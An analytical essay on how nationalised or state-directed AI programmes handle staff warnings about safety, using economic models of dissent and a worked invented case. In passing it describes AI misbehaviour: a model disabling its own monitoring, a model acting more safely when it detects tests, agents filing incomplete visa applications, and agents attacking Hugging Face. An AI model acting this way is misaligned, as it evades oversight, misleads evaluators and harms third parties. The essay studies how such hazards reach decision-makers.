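# How state-run and nationalised AI programmes handle staff who warn about safety

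## State control of AI and the warnings it may have to handle

Safety dissent is a staff member's internal warning that a decision or system is more dangerous than those in charge accept. Engineers, scientists and analysts have voiced it in nuclear programmes, space agencies and intelligence services, and governments have written laws and procedures to deal with it. In AI, the people best placed to voice it mostly work for private companies, but governments have drawn closer to those companies, and some politicians and writers want the state to own them. Anyone who designs or judges a state-run AI programme needs to know what will happen when an employee warns that a model is unsafe, and why some warnings change a decision while others only harm the person who gave them.

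Nobody has documented a nationalised programme (one that a government owns or has taken over from private firms) that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Without direct evidence, researchers have to work from older state programmes, the behaviour of authoritarian governments and unrealised plans for a government AI project.

### What counts as dissent

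The definition requires a gap between what an employee believes and what the people in charge accept, so a high estimate of danger is not enough. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) describes two researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In response, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's figure amounts to dissent only if his managers put the risk lower, or act as though they did. Coxon's announcement does not meet the definition because he made it in public and on his way out, though any objection he had raised with his managers beforehand would.

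Staff can dissent about quite different things, and the differences decide who is competent to answer them.

A *technical finding* is a claim that an AI system is unsafe. For example, an engineer might report that a model switched off its own monitoring during a trial. Someone with the right skills and access can check the claim, and it may turn out to be wrong without anyone having behaved badly.

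A *report of broken rules* is a claim about conduct, for example that managers skipped a review the programme's procedures required. An investigator can settle much of it from records and interviews, without a deep understanding of the model. Whistleblower laws fit this kind of complaint best.

An *objection to the programme's purpose* is a claim that the work should not go ahead at all, or not as a race, or not under this government. Experiments and audits cannot settle it. In a democracy the decision belongs to elected leaders, who can hear the objection and reject it and still have done their job properly. The employee can then accept the decision, ask for other work or resign.

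Real warnings often mix technical findings with objections to a programme's purpose. A manager who would rather not deal with a finding can treat it as an objection to purpose and reply that policy is not the engineer's business. Colleagues also discount faults reported by someone who opposes the whole programme, because that person has a motive to look for them, although the motive has no bearing on whether the faults exist. Whoever receives a mixed warning does better to answer each claim separately.

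### How much the state controls

The degree of state control determines who has the power to act on a warning.

Under a *contract*, the government buys a model or a service from a company. The company keeps its managers and chooses what to train. An employee's warning goes to those managers, and officials learn of it only if the contract requires the company to report it or someone chooses to tell them.

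*Direction* means that the government sets the goals or makes the key decisions, whoever owns the organisation. An engineer in a state-directed programme may convince her employer and still change nothing, because the employer has no power over the decision she is worried about.

Under *full ownership*, the programme is nationalised. The state pays the staff and decides what is secret and how the model is used. An employee who falls out with the state may also find no other employer in the field.

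*Part-ownership* is harder to classify, because the size of a stake is a poor guide to control. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel under a 2025 agreement and took no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A shareholder on those terms has no special right to hear from a worried engineer. A "golden share" can be a tiny holding, but it carries a veto. Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want governments to hold golden shares in AI companies, with a veto for cases where public safety is at risk. With one golden share, a government could stop a dangerous release that it might not even be told about if it held a tenth of the ordinary shares instead. The percentage a state owns therefore matters less to how a programme handles dissent than who can change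 the decision and who can harm the dissenter's career.

### Arrangements in December 2026

The most prominent link between the US government and the leading AI developers is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed at the White House in late September, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists the four promises they made. Each company will build internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to ensure the controls work, have an external auditor evaluate the controls and the team, and have an independent board committee oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

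President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, might still be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that likes the approach. Cato also complains that the text leaves the government's role unclear, including when and how officials may intervene.

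CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the dates that officials and the six companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

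The internal team is a natural place to take a technical finding, and an employee could plausibly report to the auditor or the board committee that the company has broken its own rules. But none of the four promises protects an employee who goes to these bodies, and there is no obvious place to take an objection to the company's purpose.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the government's task force on AI, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other senior members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency for federal employment. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its main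 product is a set of recommendations to the president, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not work as an AI research laboratory.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" among its subjects. According to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the charter, adds that the Force will leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk and look for improvements under existing government powers. The charter allows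 an extension beyond 120 days or a transfer of the Force's functions to a government agency. A transfer would probably matter more for staff later, since a permanent agency would need permanent rules about who may report to it.

Part of the Force's work already comes close to handling warnings. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to alert the government early to breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and similar problems. Clayton has explained the need for it by citing a case at Anthropic, whose AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force is considering whether to make these alerts compulsory.

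Under this system, the company reports incidents. MeriTalk mentions no route for an employee who thinks the company's report is late or incomplete. An incident system also does not easily catch warnings about something that has not happened yet, such as a researcher's suspicion that the next model will be dangerous.

Other US agencies are mainly at the contract end of the scale. The Pentagon buys access to models that private firms have trained. The Department of Energy's national laboratories work jointly with AI companies, contributing supercomputers, scientific data and expertise in weapons and security. Neither department has a publicly known programme to train its own frontier models.

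China is harder to classify. Its government sets national priorities for AI and backs institutes that train large models, such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These institutes are the closest thing to a state-run programme in the field. But the Chinese models that compete near the frontier come from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which the state regulates and guides but does not own outright. Outsiders cannot easily establish how often officials intervene in those companies' technical decisions.

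| Degree of control | What the government decides | Example in December 2026 | Who trains frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Nothing directly | The White House accord; the Super Intelligence Force in its advisory role | The companies |
| Contract | What it buys | Pentagon and Energy Department work with AI firms | The suppliers |
| Direction | Goals or key decisions | China's state-backed institutes | Mostly companies outside these institutes |
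| Part-ownership | Whatever rights come with the shares | No confirmed stake in a frontier developer | Not applicable |
| Full ownership | Everything, including employment | No known frontier programme | Not applicable |

### The argument over nationalisation

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In the same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would end up running such an effort, which he called "The Project". Both were concerned with national security, above all competition with China.

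In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the large AI companies. According to Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, the shares would go into a $7 trillion fund that pays every person in the country $1,000 a year, and the public would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Ackerman went further at the end of October in his column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which presents AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich men should not control. Three days later, after readers had thought he was proposing a bailout, he clarified that the owners should get nothing. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

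Buying the leading AI firms would cost trillions of dollars, since Anthropic alone is valued at $1.6 trillion, according to Head Topics. Ackerman proposes that the government not pay, but the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so he would need a way around that requirement.

Smaller stakes look more likely. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Abdullahi noted in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) that this prospect raised concerns about conflicts of interest in regulation. When TIME asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

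In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, because both rest on the premise that AI matters too much to leave to competitive markets. In his view, societies use markets to find out which ideas work. He argues that once the state is a co-owner, officials have to choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and they will choose politically. He thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulation can deal with the real concerns.

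Thierer writes about innovation and freedom, not staff, but his argument has a consequence for dissent. When several companies compete, an engineer whose technical finding is not believed at one can move to another, and a rival that makes the opposite choice provides a comparison, but a single national programme allows neither.

Supporters of public ownership can fairly argue that competition gives companies a reason to brush warnings aside, since a firm courting investors has little wish to announce that its product is unsafe. This is a much weaker argument for state control, because governments compete too. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks relayed by Hindustan Times. Nationalisation would remove the investors but not the rival country, and officials could invoke national security against a dissenter more easily than a company's managers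 can. The state would also become both developer and regulator, so a warning that embarrassed the programme would embarrass the body that is supposed to investigate it. None of this shows that a state programme must handle dissent badly, but someone would have to design protections for staff who raise concerns, because a change of owner would not provide them.

### What older programmes can stand in for

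Nuclear, space and intelligence programmes resemble a future AI programme in several ways that matter for staff. Much of their work is secret, so employees cannot freely describe a problem to a journalist or an outside expert. Their leaders believe they are competing with a foreign rival, which makes delay look dangerous. Many of the people who understand the technology work for contractors, so their warnings have to pass from one organisation to another before reaching an official. Private contractors and universities run most of the US Energy Department's laboratories. A government that wanted AI researchers quickly would probably hire them through the companies where they already work.

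Reactors and launch vehicles take years to build, whereas AI developers release new models within months of one another. A six-month review may be tolerable for a reactor but too late for a training run that starts next month.

The science is also less settled. Nuclear engineers can compare a pressure reading with a limit their profession accepts, but AI researchers often have no such limit. The accord's six signatories are only now writing minimum standards for their internal controls. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, told reporters that no technical measure can yet guarantee that a "kill switch" for a runaway model would work, according to Head Topics. Unlike a steel valve, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

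The older evidence applies to AI programmes unevenly. It is strongest on why people keep quiet, because fear of losing a job or a security clearance (the government's permission to see secret information) depends far more on employers and laws than on the technology. There is little reason to expect AI researchers to be braver than nuclear engineers. The evidence on procedures for settling technical disagreements is weaker, because those procedures assume more time and more agreed standards than an AI programme would have. Intelligence agencies are a good guide to secrecy, but they are less useful on technical findings because their best-known internal disputes are about whether surveillance was lawful. Automated welfare systems are technically closer to AI, but their staff seldom face such severe secrecy laws.

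The record is also biased, because historians and inquiries study disasters. Correct warnings that managers ignored are documented at length, but false alarms and correct warnings that managers quietly acted on may leave almost no record. Famous cases therefore make warnings look more reliable, and managers less responsive, than they usually are.

### An invented case

An invented example lets readers compare procedures on the same facts. A nationalised AI programme employs 2,000 people and does most of its work in secret. Twenty of them have seen evidence that the current model behaves more safely when it detects that it is being tested. A larger training run starts in 14 days, and the programme's leaders relied on the test results when they decided to go ahead.

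The tests may understate the danger. Suppose the testers ran 1,000 trials. In 900, the model detected the test and did nothing harmful. In the other 100, it did not detect the test and did something harmful five times. The report to the director shows five failures in 1,000, or 0.5%. If the 100 undetected trials resemble real use, the failure rate in real use is 5%, ten times the reported rate.

But the twenty could be wrong. Five failures in 100 is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 11%. The trials the model did not recognise as tests may also differ from the others in some way unrelated to detection; perhaps they contained harder tasks. Staff have to use the model's written reasoning or internal activity to infer which tests it has detected, and competent colleagues will disagree about the inference. New trials that look more like ordinary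 use would help, but designing and running them properly might take longer than 14 days.

This case includes all three kinds of dissent. The finding that the test results understate the risk is technical. If the programme's rules require a valid safety test before a larger run, and a manager knew of the problem and signed anyway, some of the twenty can also report that rules were broken. One or two of them may think that no government should be training such a model.

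The director could make either of two mistakes. She could start the run and build a more capable model with the same hidden fault, which may then be harder to detect. Or she could delay an expensive national programme, perhaps for months, over a pattern that disappears when it is checked again. She cannot weigh these risks unless she knows about the disagreement, and on the first of the 14 days she has only the report containing the 0.5% figure.

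## Estimating how many warnings will be voiced

The director in the invented case will learn that her 0.5% figure is disputed only if at least one of the twenty people who have seen the evidence tells her. Economists and political scientists have built models of such decisions, mostly with companies and dictatorships in mind. The models show what would make the twenty more or less likely to speak, but they can't be used to predict how many will.

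### The choice facing one employee

An employee who weighs up the consequences will speak if

p × B > r × C

where p is the chance that her warning changes the decision, B is the value she puts on that change, r is the chance of reprisal (harm to her job, clearance or standing because she spoke) and C is what the reprisal would cost her.

Suppose she measures B and C in years of pay. She would give up four years' pay to have the training run delayed, and she thinks a warning has a 10% chance of delaying it, so p × B is 0.4. She puts the chance of reprisal at 30% and expects it to cost her one year's pay, so r × C is 0.3. Because p × B is slightly larger, she speaks. If she then hears that the director has already decided, p might fall to 5% and p × B to 0.2, and she would keep quiet even though nobody has threatened her. A promise not to punish staff lowers r, but it does not raise p for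 an engineer who thinks nobody will listen.

All four quantities are her own estimates. If staff believe that a programme punishes people who warn, they will act as if it does, even if it never punishes anyone. B also depends on how sure she is of her evidence, because a delay is worth less to her if the fault may not exist.

An employee's decision to warn is complicated by having colleagues who could do it instead. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that followed his 1970 book of the same name, the economist Albert Hirschman (1974) observed that people who want a policy changed often stay quiet and hope someone else will make the effort, since everyone benefits whoever does the work. People who seem apathetic may therefore care strongly about the change.

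This can make a large group quieter than a small one. Suppose all twenty people have the payoffs above, and one warning does as much good as several, so speaking is useful only if nobody else speaks. In the balanced outcome, where each person is indifferent between speaking and silence, the chance that the other nineteen stay silent must be 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. Each person then speaks only 1.5% of the time, and all twenty stay silent 74% of the time. If only two people had the evidence, both would stay silent 56% of the time, and a person who knew she was the only witness would always speak. Real groups may do better, since a second warning usually adds weight and managers find it harder to punish twenty people than one. Still, a director can't assume that a problem many people know about will reach her.

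Hirschman also saw reason for optimism, because some people find protest fulfilling when the public interest is at stake. For them, the effort of protesting becomes a benefit instead of a burden. He expected customers to stop buying a food that had lost its taste but to complain about one that endangered their health. Many AI safety researchers presumably chose their work because they care about the danger, and some would speak up even when r × C is larger than p × B. But Hirschman thought the appetite for public action fluctuates far more than ordinary tastes do, so it is a poor basis for a safety procedure.

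### Advice that follows the leader's opinion

An employee can also voice a warning but leave most of it out. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why this happens even when the boss wants the truth. Suppose the boss needs to estimate a model's failure rate. She has a rough estimate of her own, and an employee can get a better one by working hard. She would like to reward that work, but if nobody will ever learn the true rate, she can only check how close the employee's figure is to hers (*Why Yes Men*, Overcoming Bias). An employee who can guess her estimate therefore gains by moving his report towards it.

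In the invented case, a tester who has calculated a failure rate of 5% might report "around 1%" if he knows that the director believes it is 0.5%. She would probably take his figure as independent support for her own, even though her belief had influenced it. A count of warnings would miss this problem, because he did report a higher number than hers.

Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, because its workers then stay honest, even though they put in somewhat less effort. Government pay scales partly do this, since they depend more on grade and length of service than on a manager's yearly review. Promotions and interesting assignments still depend on that review, though. A programme could instead judge testers by how well their estimates match the results of later trials. That would work for a failure rate that new trials can measure, but if the director cancels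 a training run, nobody finds out whether the model would have been dangerous.

Some leaders also have a reason to choose advisers who would not notice a danger. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model a dictator who relies on an adviser to tell him whether his regime is vulnerable. If it is, he can save himself with a policy he would otherwise avoid. An adviser who secretly prefers the opposition can assure him that all is well and wait for him to fall, but only a competent adviser knows when that lie will work.

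A numerical example shows how incompetence produces loyalty. Suppose the regime is vulnerable 20% of the time, and every adviser sees a warning sign when it is. An excellent adviser sees the sign only then, so he can be certain the regime is vulnerable. A mediocre adviser also sees it in half of the safe periods, so the regime is vulnerable only one-third of the times he sees it. Let the wage for loyalty and the punishment for a failed betrayal both be worth 1. When the sign appears, the excellent adviser will betray the dictator for any reward above 1. The mediocre adviser would receive the reward one time in three and be punished the other two, so he will betray the dictator only for a reward above 5. A dictator who hires the mediocre adviser therefore gets more loyalty but worse decisions.

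Repression makes this worse in Egorov and Sonin's model. A dictator who has repressed his opponents faces fewer challenges but can expect harsher treatment if he falls. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty, and the advice he receives gets even worse. Egorov and Sonin mention exceptions, such as the technocratic reforms under Francisco Franco in Spain in the late 1950s.

The head of an AI programme in a democracy risks dismissal or an embarrassing inquiry, so the motive is weaker. A government that thinks its survival depends on AI may also have to employ brilliant people whatever their loyalties. But a director who has publicly vouched for a model has some reason to prefer testers who won't find fault with it. Protecting those testers from reprisal would not help much, because they would have little to report. An estimate of the number of warnings therefore has to start with how many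 people can recognise the hazard.

### When a leader gains from disagreement

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, give leaders a selfish reason to employ people who disagree with them. In their model, a manager chooses between two projects and an employee carries out her choice. She has private evidence about which project is right, but she also has a favourite. The employee works harder if he likes the project or trusts that she based her choice on evidence. The project succeeds only if it is the right one and he works hard.

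Suppose the two projects are launching a model and delaying it. The manager values a successful launch twice as much as a successful delay. Her evidence, which is right 70% of the time, favours delay. Employees have a 90% chance of working hard on a project they like and a 30% chance on one they dislike.

If 90% of employees share her preference for launching, she can expect hard work 84% of the time after an order to launch and 36% of the time after an order to delay. Launching is then worth 0.50 to her (0.3 × 0.84 × 2) and delaying 0.25 (0.7 × 0.36 × 1), so she launches against her own evidence. If employees are evenly split, she can expect hard work 60% of the time after either order. Delaying is then worth 0.42 and launching 0.36, so she follows her evidence and delays. With these numbers, she follows her evidence as long as no more than about 58% of employees share her preference.

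People put less effort into projects they dislike, so disagreement between a manager and her staff can reduce their effort. Landier and colleagues conclude that disagreement is most useful when the manager has a lot of information that her staff lack. Applying this to government, they think a politically neutral agency is useful when politicians have special knowledge, for instance about whether the public will accept a reform. They think it is better to politicise the agency, so that its staff are motivated, when politicians know little more than the agency does, as with the likelihood of a terrorist attack.

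A dangerous AI model is more like the terrorist attack, since the director knows no more about it than her engineers do. The theory's advice for such cases, to hire enthusiasts, does not apply directly here. It assumes an employee who has no evidence of his own and receives his order too late to change it, whereas the twenty have evidence the director lacks and two weeks to present it. The theory's point about how recruitment affects leaders still applies. If a programme hires only people who want to win the race, its director can ignore unwelcome evidence without worrying that her staff will be slow to carry out her orders.

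### The public resignations of 2026

An employee who can neither accept a decision nor change it may leave. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called leaving "exit" and speaking up "voice", and thought that loyalty inclines people to stay and argue. Easy exit weakens voice, because employees who can easily leave have little reason to risk trouble with their boss. Exit does the most damage when an organisation's most valuable members leave.

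Suppose five of the twenty are very worried and each has a 20% chance of reporting, while the other fifteen each have a 3% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports is 21%. If the five very worried people resign without explanation, it rises to 63%.

AI companies supply the nearest thing to a baseline for a state programme, because their staff work on the same technology and can take a job with a rival. Several left publicly in 2026, including Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson wrote in The Atlantic after leaving that the company's culture was "broken" and that it was not taking enough care as it moved from one launch to the next. He wanted the layers of redundancy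 and slow planning found at nuclear plants and busy airports. He also raised the problem in the invented case, that models may recognise safety tests. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because he objected to the purpose of his team's work, which was to design chips that make AI faster and cheaper, when he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

Hirschman thought managers learn little from silent exit, because they can see that someone is unhappy but not why. They may not learn even that if unhappy customers move among equally bad suppliers and each supplier gains as many as it loses. Researchers who move between AI companies could hide their dissatisfaction in the same way. A public resignation avoids this problem by combining exit with voice.

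These departures got attention. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter, thezvi, and sympathises with the people resigning, calls Coxon's a tipping point. He cites Nate Soares, a campaigner against superintelligent AI who once struggled to interest lawmakers. About six members of Congress came in with urgent questions during a meeting Soares had arranged with one. Legislators were also reacting to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, so the resignations were not the only cause of their interest. It is harder to tell whether the resignations changed any decision inside the companies.

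Most people who speak publicly have already left their employer. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, interviewed current and former employees of AI companies about their views on existential risk, and the interviewees tended to be former employees. The commentator thezvi attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the inequality, since former employees no longer have a job there to lose.

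Outsiders can't calculate a reporting rate from a handful of resignations, because they don't know how many employees had the same worries, or how many raised them internally and got a satisfactory answer. The 2026 cases suggest that many people wait until they have left to speak publicly, even in an industry where they can find other work.

### When the state is the only employer

C may rise if the employee from the first example works for a nationalised programme. In a competitive industry, she expected reprisal to cost her one year's pay. If the state is the only employer in her field, she might have to take a job at half the salary for ten years, which would cost her five years' pay. With p × B still at 0.4, she would then speak only if she put the chance of reprisal below 8%, compared with 40% when a rival could hire her.

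Secrecy also removes much of the value of a public resignation. Americans with a security clearance sign a non-disclosure agreement that binds them after they leave, and revealing some kinds of secret information is a crime. A former employee could probably announce that she had resigned over safety, but she could not describe the test results. Officials may also be slower to resign. Hirschman remarked on the extreme reluctance of Americans in public office to resign in protest.

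Outsiders would be less able to take up her warning. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that with a single project, fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Competing companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If managers listen because of outside pressure, losing that pressure lowers p.

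Several effects make staff more likely to voice warnings in a state programme than in a company, and the most obvious involves shares. Suppose the employee owned shares in her company worth ten years' pay, and a delay would cut their value by a tenth. A successful warning would then cost her a year's pay. B would fall from four to three, making p × B equal to r × C, and she would no longer have a reason to prefer speaking to silence. If dismissal also meant losing shares she had not yet received, C would rise too. An employee paid only a government salary would face neither loss.

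The state could also apply one safety threshold to everyone. A company manager can answer a warning by saying that a rival will train the same model anyway, and if he is right, stopping the run achieves little. In a single national programme, stopping the run would stop that work throughout the country, which raises B. A clear threshold may also raise p, because an engineer can show that a result exceeds it. But a badly chosen threshold would apply everywhere too.

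The pressure to hurry would not disappear either. Forethought expects less racing between Western projects but notes that teams inside a single project might still compete. A government that had centralised AI development to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at a crucial moment. Checks and balances could compensate for some of this, but leaders can reverse such policies more easily than they can end competition. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power.

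Staff who can't leave a national programme might even give more internal warnings. Hirschman argued that when two firms have invested heavily in dealing with each other, voice becomes more attractive than exit because breaking off is so expensive. Staff who can't leave have a similar reason to try to improve the programme. But that holds only if speaking is reasonably safe, because dismissal also does more harm when there is no other employer to go to. In the example, cutting the chance of reprisal from 30% to 5% would lower r × C from 1.5 to 0.25, and the employee would speak.

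Having only one employer makes reprisal more damaging to staff, whereas a single threshold helps only if leaders choose a good one and respect it. Staff of a nationalised programme will therefore probably voice fewer warnings than staff of competing companies, unless the government takes deliberate steps to prevent this. It could, for example, own several laboratories with separate management, so that people could move between them. The United States did this with nuclear weapons when it opened a laboratory at Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos.

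### Drawing conclusions from silence

In the invented case, fourteen days pass and nobody warns the director. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely the twenty were to speak up if the hazard was real.

Suppose she initially puts the chance of a real hazard at 10%, and assume for now that nobody raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 programmes like hers, 100 would then have a dangerous model. If each of the twenty people reports a real hazard with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. She would therefore hear nothing in about 36 of the 100 dangerous programmes and in all 900 safe ones, so silence lowers her estimate from 10% to 36 ÷ 936, or about 4%. If each person instead reports with a probability of 0.2, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 0.01, and silence lowers her estimate to about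 0.1%.

False alarms make silence less reassuring. If each person also had a 2% chance of warning about a safe model, the director would hear no warnings in only about 601 of the 900 safe programmes. With a reporting probability of 0.05, the chance of a hazard would be 5.6% after silence and about 18% after at least one warning, which justifies a check but is far from proof.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the twenty decide independently. If they share a supervisor, his attitude affects them all. Suppose half of all supervisors welcome bad news, and each person under them reports with a probability of 0.39. The other half discourage it, and the probability falls to 0.01. The average is still 0.2, but the chance that all twenty stay silent is now 41%, almost entirely because of the discouraging supervisors. If all twenty do stay silent, the chance of a hazard is about 4%, much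 the same as if they had decided independently but each been far less likely to report.

| How the twenty report a real hazard | Chance that all stay silent | Chance of a hazard after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with probability 0.05 | 36% | 3.8% |
| Independently, each with probability 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Average of 0.2, one shared supervisor | 41% | 4.3% |
| Average of 0.2, four supervisors with five people each | 7% | 0.8% |

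A staff survey that reports only average willingness to speak could not distinguish the last three rows. The director would need the results for each supervisor separately.

A whole group can also stay silent without any pressure from above. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models organisations whose members choose how to interpret and remember public information about their prospects, and may end up in collective denial. Twenty people whose careers depend on the next training run might all settle on the same comforting explanation for five failures in 100 trials.

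Spreading the evidence among several teams makes complete silence less likely. With four supervisors whose attitudes are unrelated, the chance falls from 41% to 7%, even though no individual is more willing to speak up. But if all four take their lead from a director who is known to want the run to start, they will tend to discourage warnings at the same time, and the chance of silence will rise back towards 41%.

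## Comparing how warnings fared under centralised rule

Supervisors are most likely to follow a director who controls their careers. In a centralised state this is normal at every level, because officials depend on their superiors for promotion. Political scientists have measured how this dependence affects the flow of information, mostly in China. Their data cover corruption, growth and grain, so they help explain how officials report bad news to their superiors but not how officials judge technical claims. Single cases such as Chernobyl are more useful for understanding those judgements.

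### Complaints that a prefecture kept to itself

In December 2014 somebody leaked the emails of the propaganda department of a Chinese prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county. Part of the department's job is to collect citizens' online complaints and report them to the province. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, compared the complaints it sent up with those it circulated only within the prefecture. Between January and November 2014 the department listed 1,412 complaints and sent 590 of them to the province.

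| Subject of the complaint | Listed | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

A county counted as having ties if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top party leaders were born or had worked there. Accusations against the prefecture made up 5.5% of the complaints the department had listed but only 2.9% of those the province received.

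Pan and Chen controlled for innocent explanations, such as the department passing on only the important complaints, the first-hand ones, or those that only the province could deal with. An accusation against the prefecture was still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed on. The 11-point gap between connected and unconnected counties is less certain, because with the controls it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Tone made a bigger difference than either, with the most positively worded complaints 51 points more likely to be passed on than the most negative. Complaints that affected a group were 46 points less likely to be passed on than complaints from one person or household.

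The department could produce this result by leaving things out of its reports, without lying. Its officials depend on the prefecture's leaders for promotion, not on the province's propaganda department, so they had good reason to protect the people they were monitoring. Leaving things out is also safer than inventing them, because an inspector can punish a false figure, but a department that reports regularly and selectively is still technically following its instructions. Most of the complaints stayed online the whole time, on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. The province could have found them, but it relied mainly on what the level below sent it.

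One prefecture is a small basis for a general claim, and the emails leave out phone calls and private conversations. Pan and Chen also cannot prove that the archive is genuine, though its size and complexity make forgery unlikely. However, they examined the careers of leaders in 54 other prefectures, and in 45 the incentives matched those in the leaked case.

This mechanism can also operate outside China and without corruption. In the invented case, suppose the head of testing depends on the head of training for her next promotion. She could send the director an accurate list of minor faults but omit the finding that the model recognises when it is being tested. Each further layer of management adds to the loss. If warnings must pass through a team leader, a contractor's manager and a department head, and each forwards half of those received, one in eight gets through.

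### Numbers that decide a career

An official can hide a complaint by leaving it out of his reports, but to hide a number that his superiors demand every year, he has to change it. A leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007 quotes Li Keqiang, later China's premier, calling GDP figures "man-made". He preferred electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans, which were harder to fake because somebody charged money for each unit.

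Provincial data give some support to his suspicion. From 2000 to 2009, the gap between a province's reported economic growth and its growth in electricity use was about one percentage point higher in years when the province changed its party secretary or governor, which is when promotions are at stake. The effect remains after controls for services and construction, which matter because an economy can also grow without using much more power, for instance by moving from factories to services. The pattern is consistent with manipulation but does not prove that anyone changed a figure.

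Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, explains why the problem is so severe in China. The government relies heavily on growth figures to evaluate local leaders, and it lacks other sources, such as press exposure and protests, that would show when those figures are wrong. Central leaders do have some private sources. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, argue that formal and informal channels substitute for each other in China's economic reporting. A leader with trusted contacts in a province may therefore tolerate official statistics that would badly mislead anyone else.

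The 0.5% failure rate in the invented case would be subject to the same pressure if the testers' careers depended on it. The director could apply Li's remedy here too, by asking for a second measure that the testers do not produce, such as automatic records of what the model does in ordinary use, and investigating when the two diverge.

### The purge of 1957 and the famine

In 1957 Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Communist Party. Educated people offered far more than he had expected, and in June the party began to punish them as "rightists". Nearly half a million people, many of them officials, received the label. Many lost their jobs and were sent to labour camps or collective farms. Criticism of the state's grain purchases was one of the main grounds for punishment.

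The following year Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise output rapidly. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, and national statistics overstated the grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and by 59% in 1959. The state based its purchases on these false figures. Between 1957 and 1959, output fell by 13% while the amount of grain the state took rose by 40%. About 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

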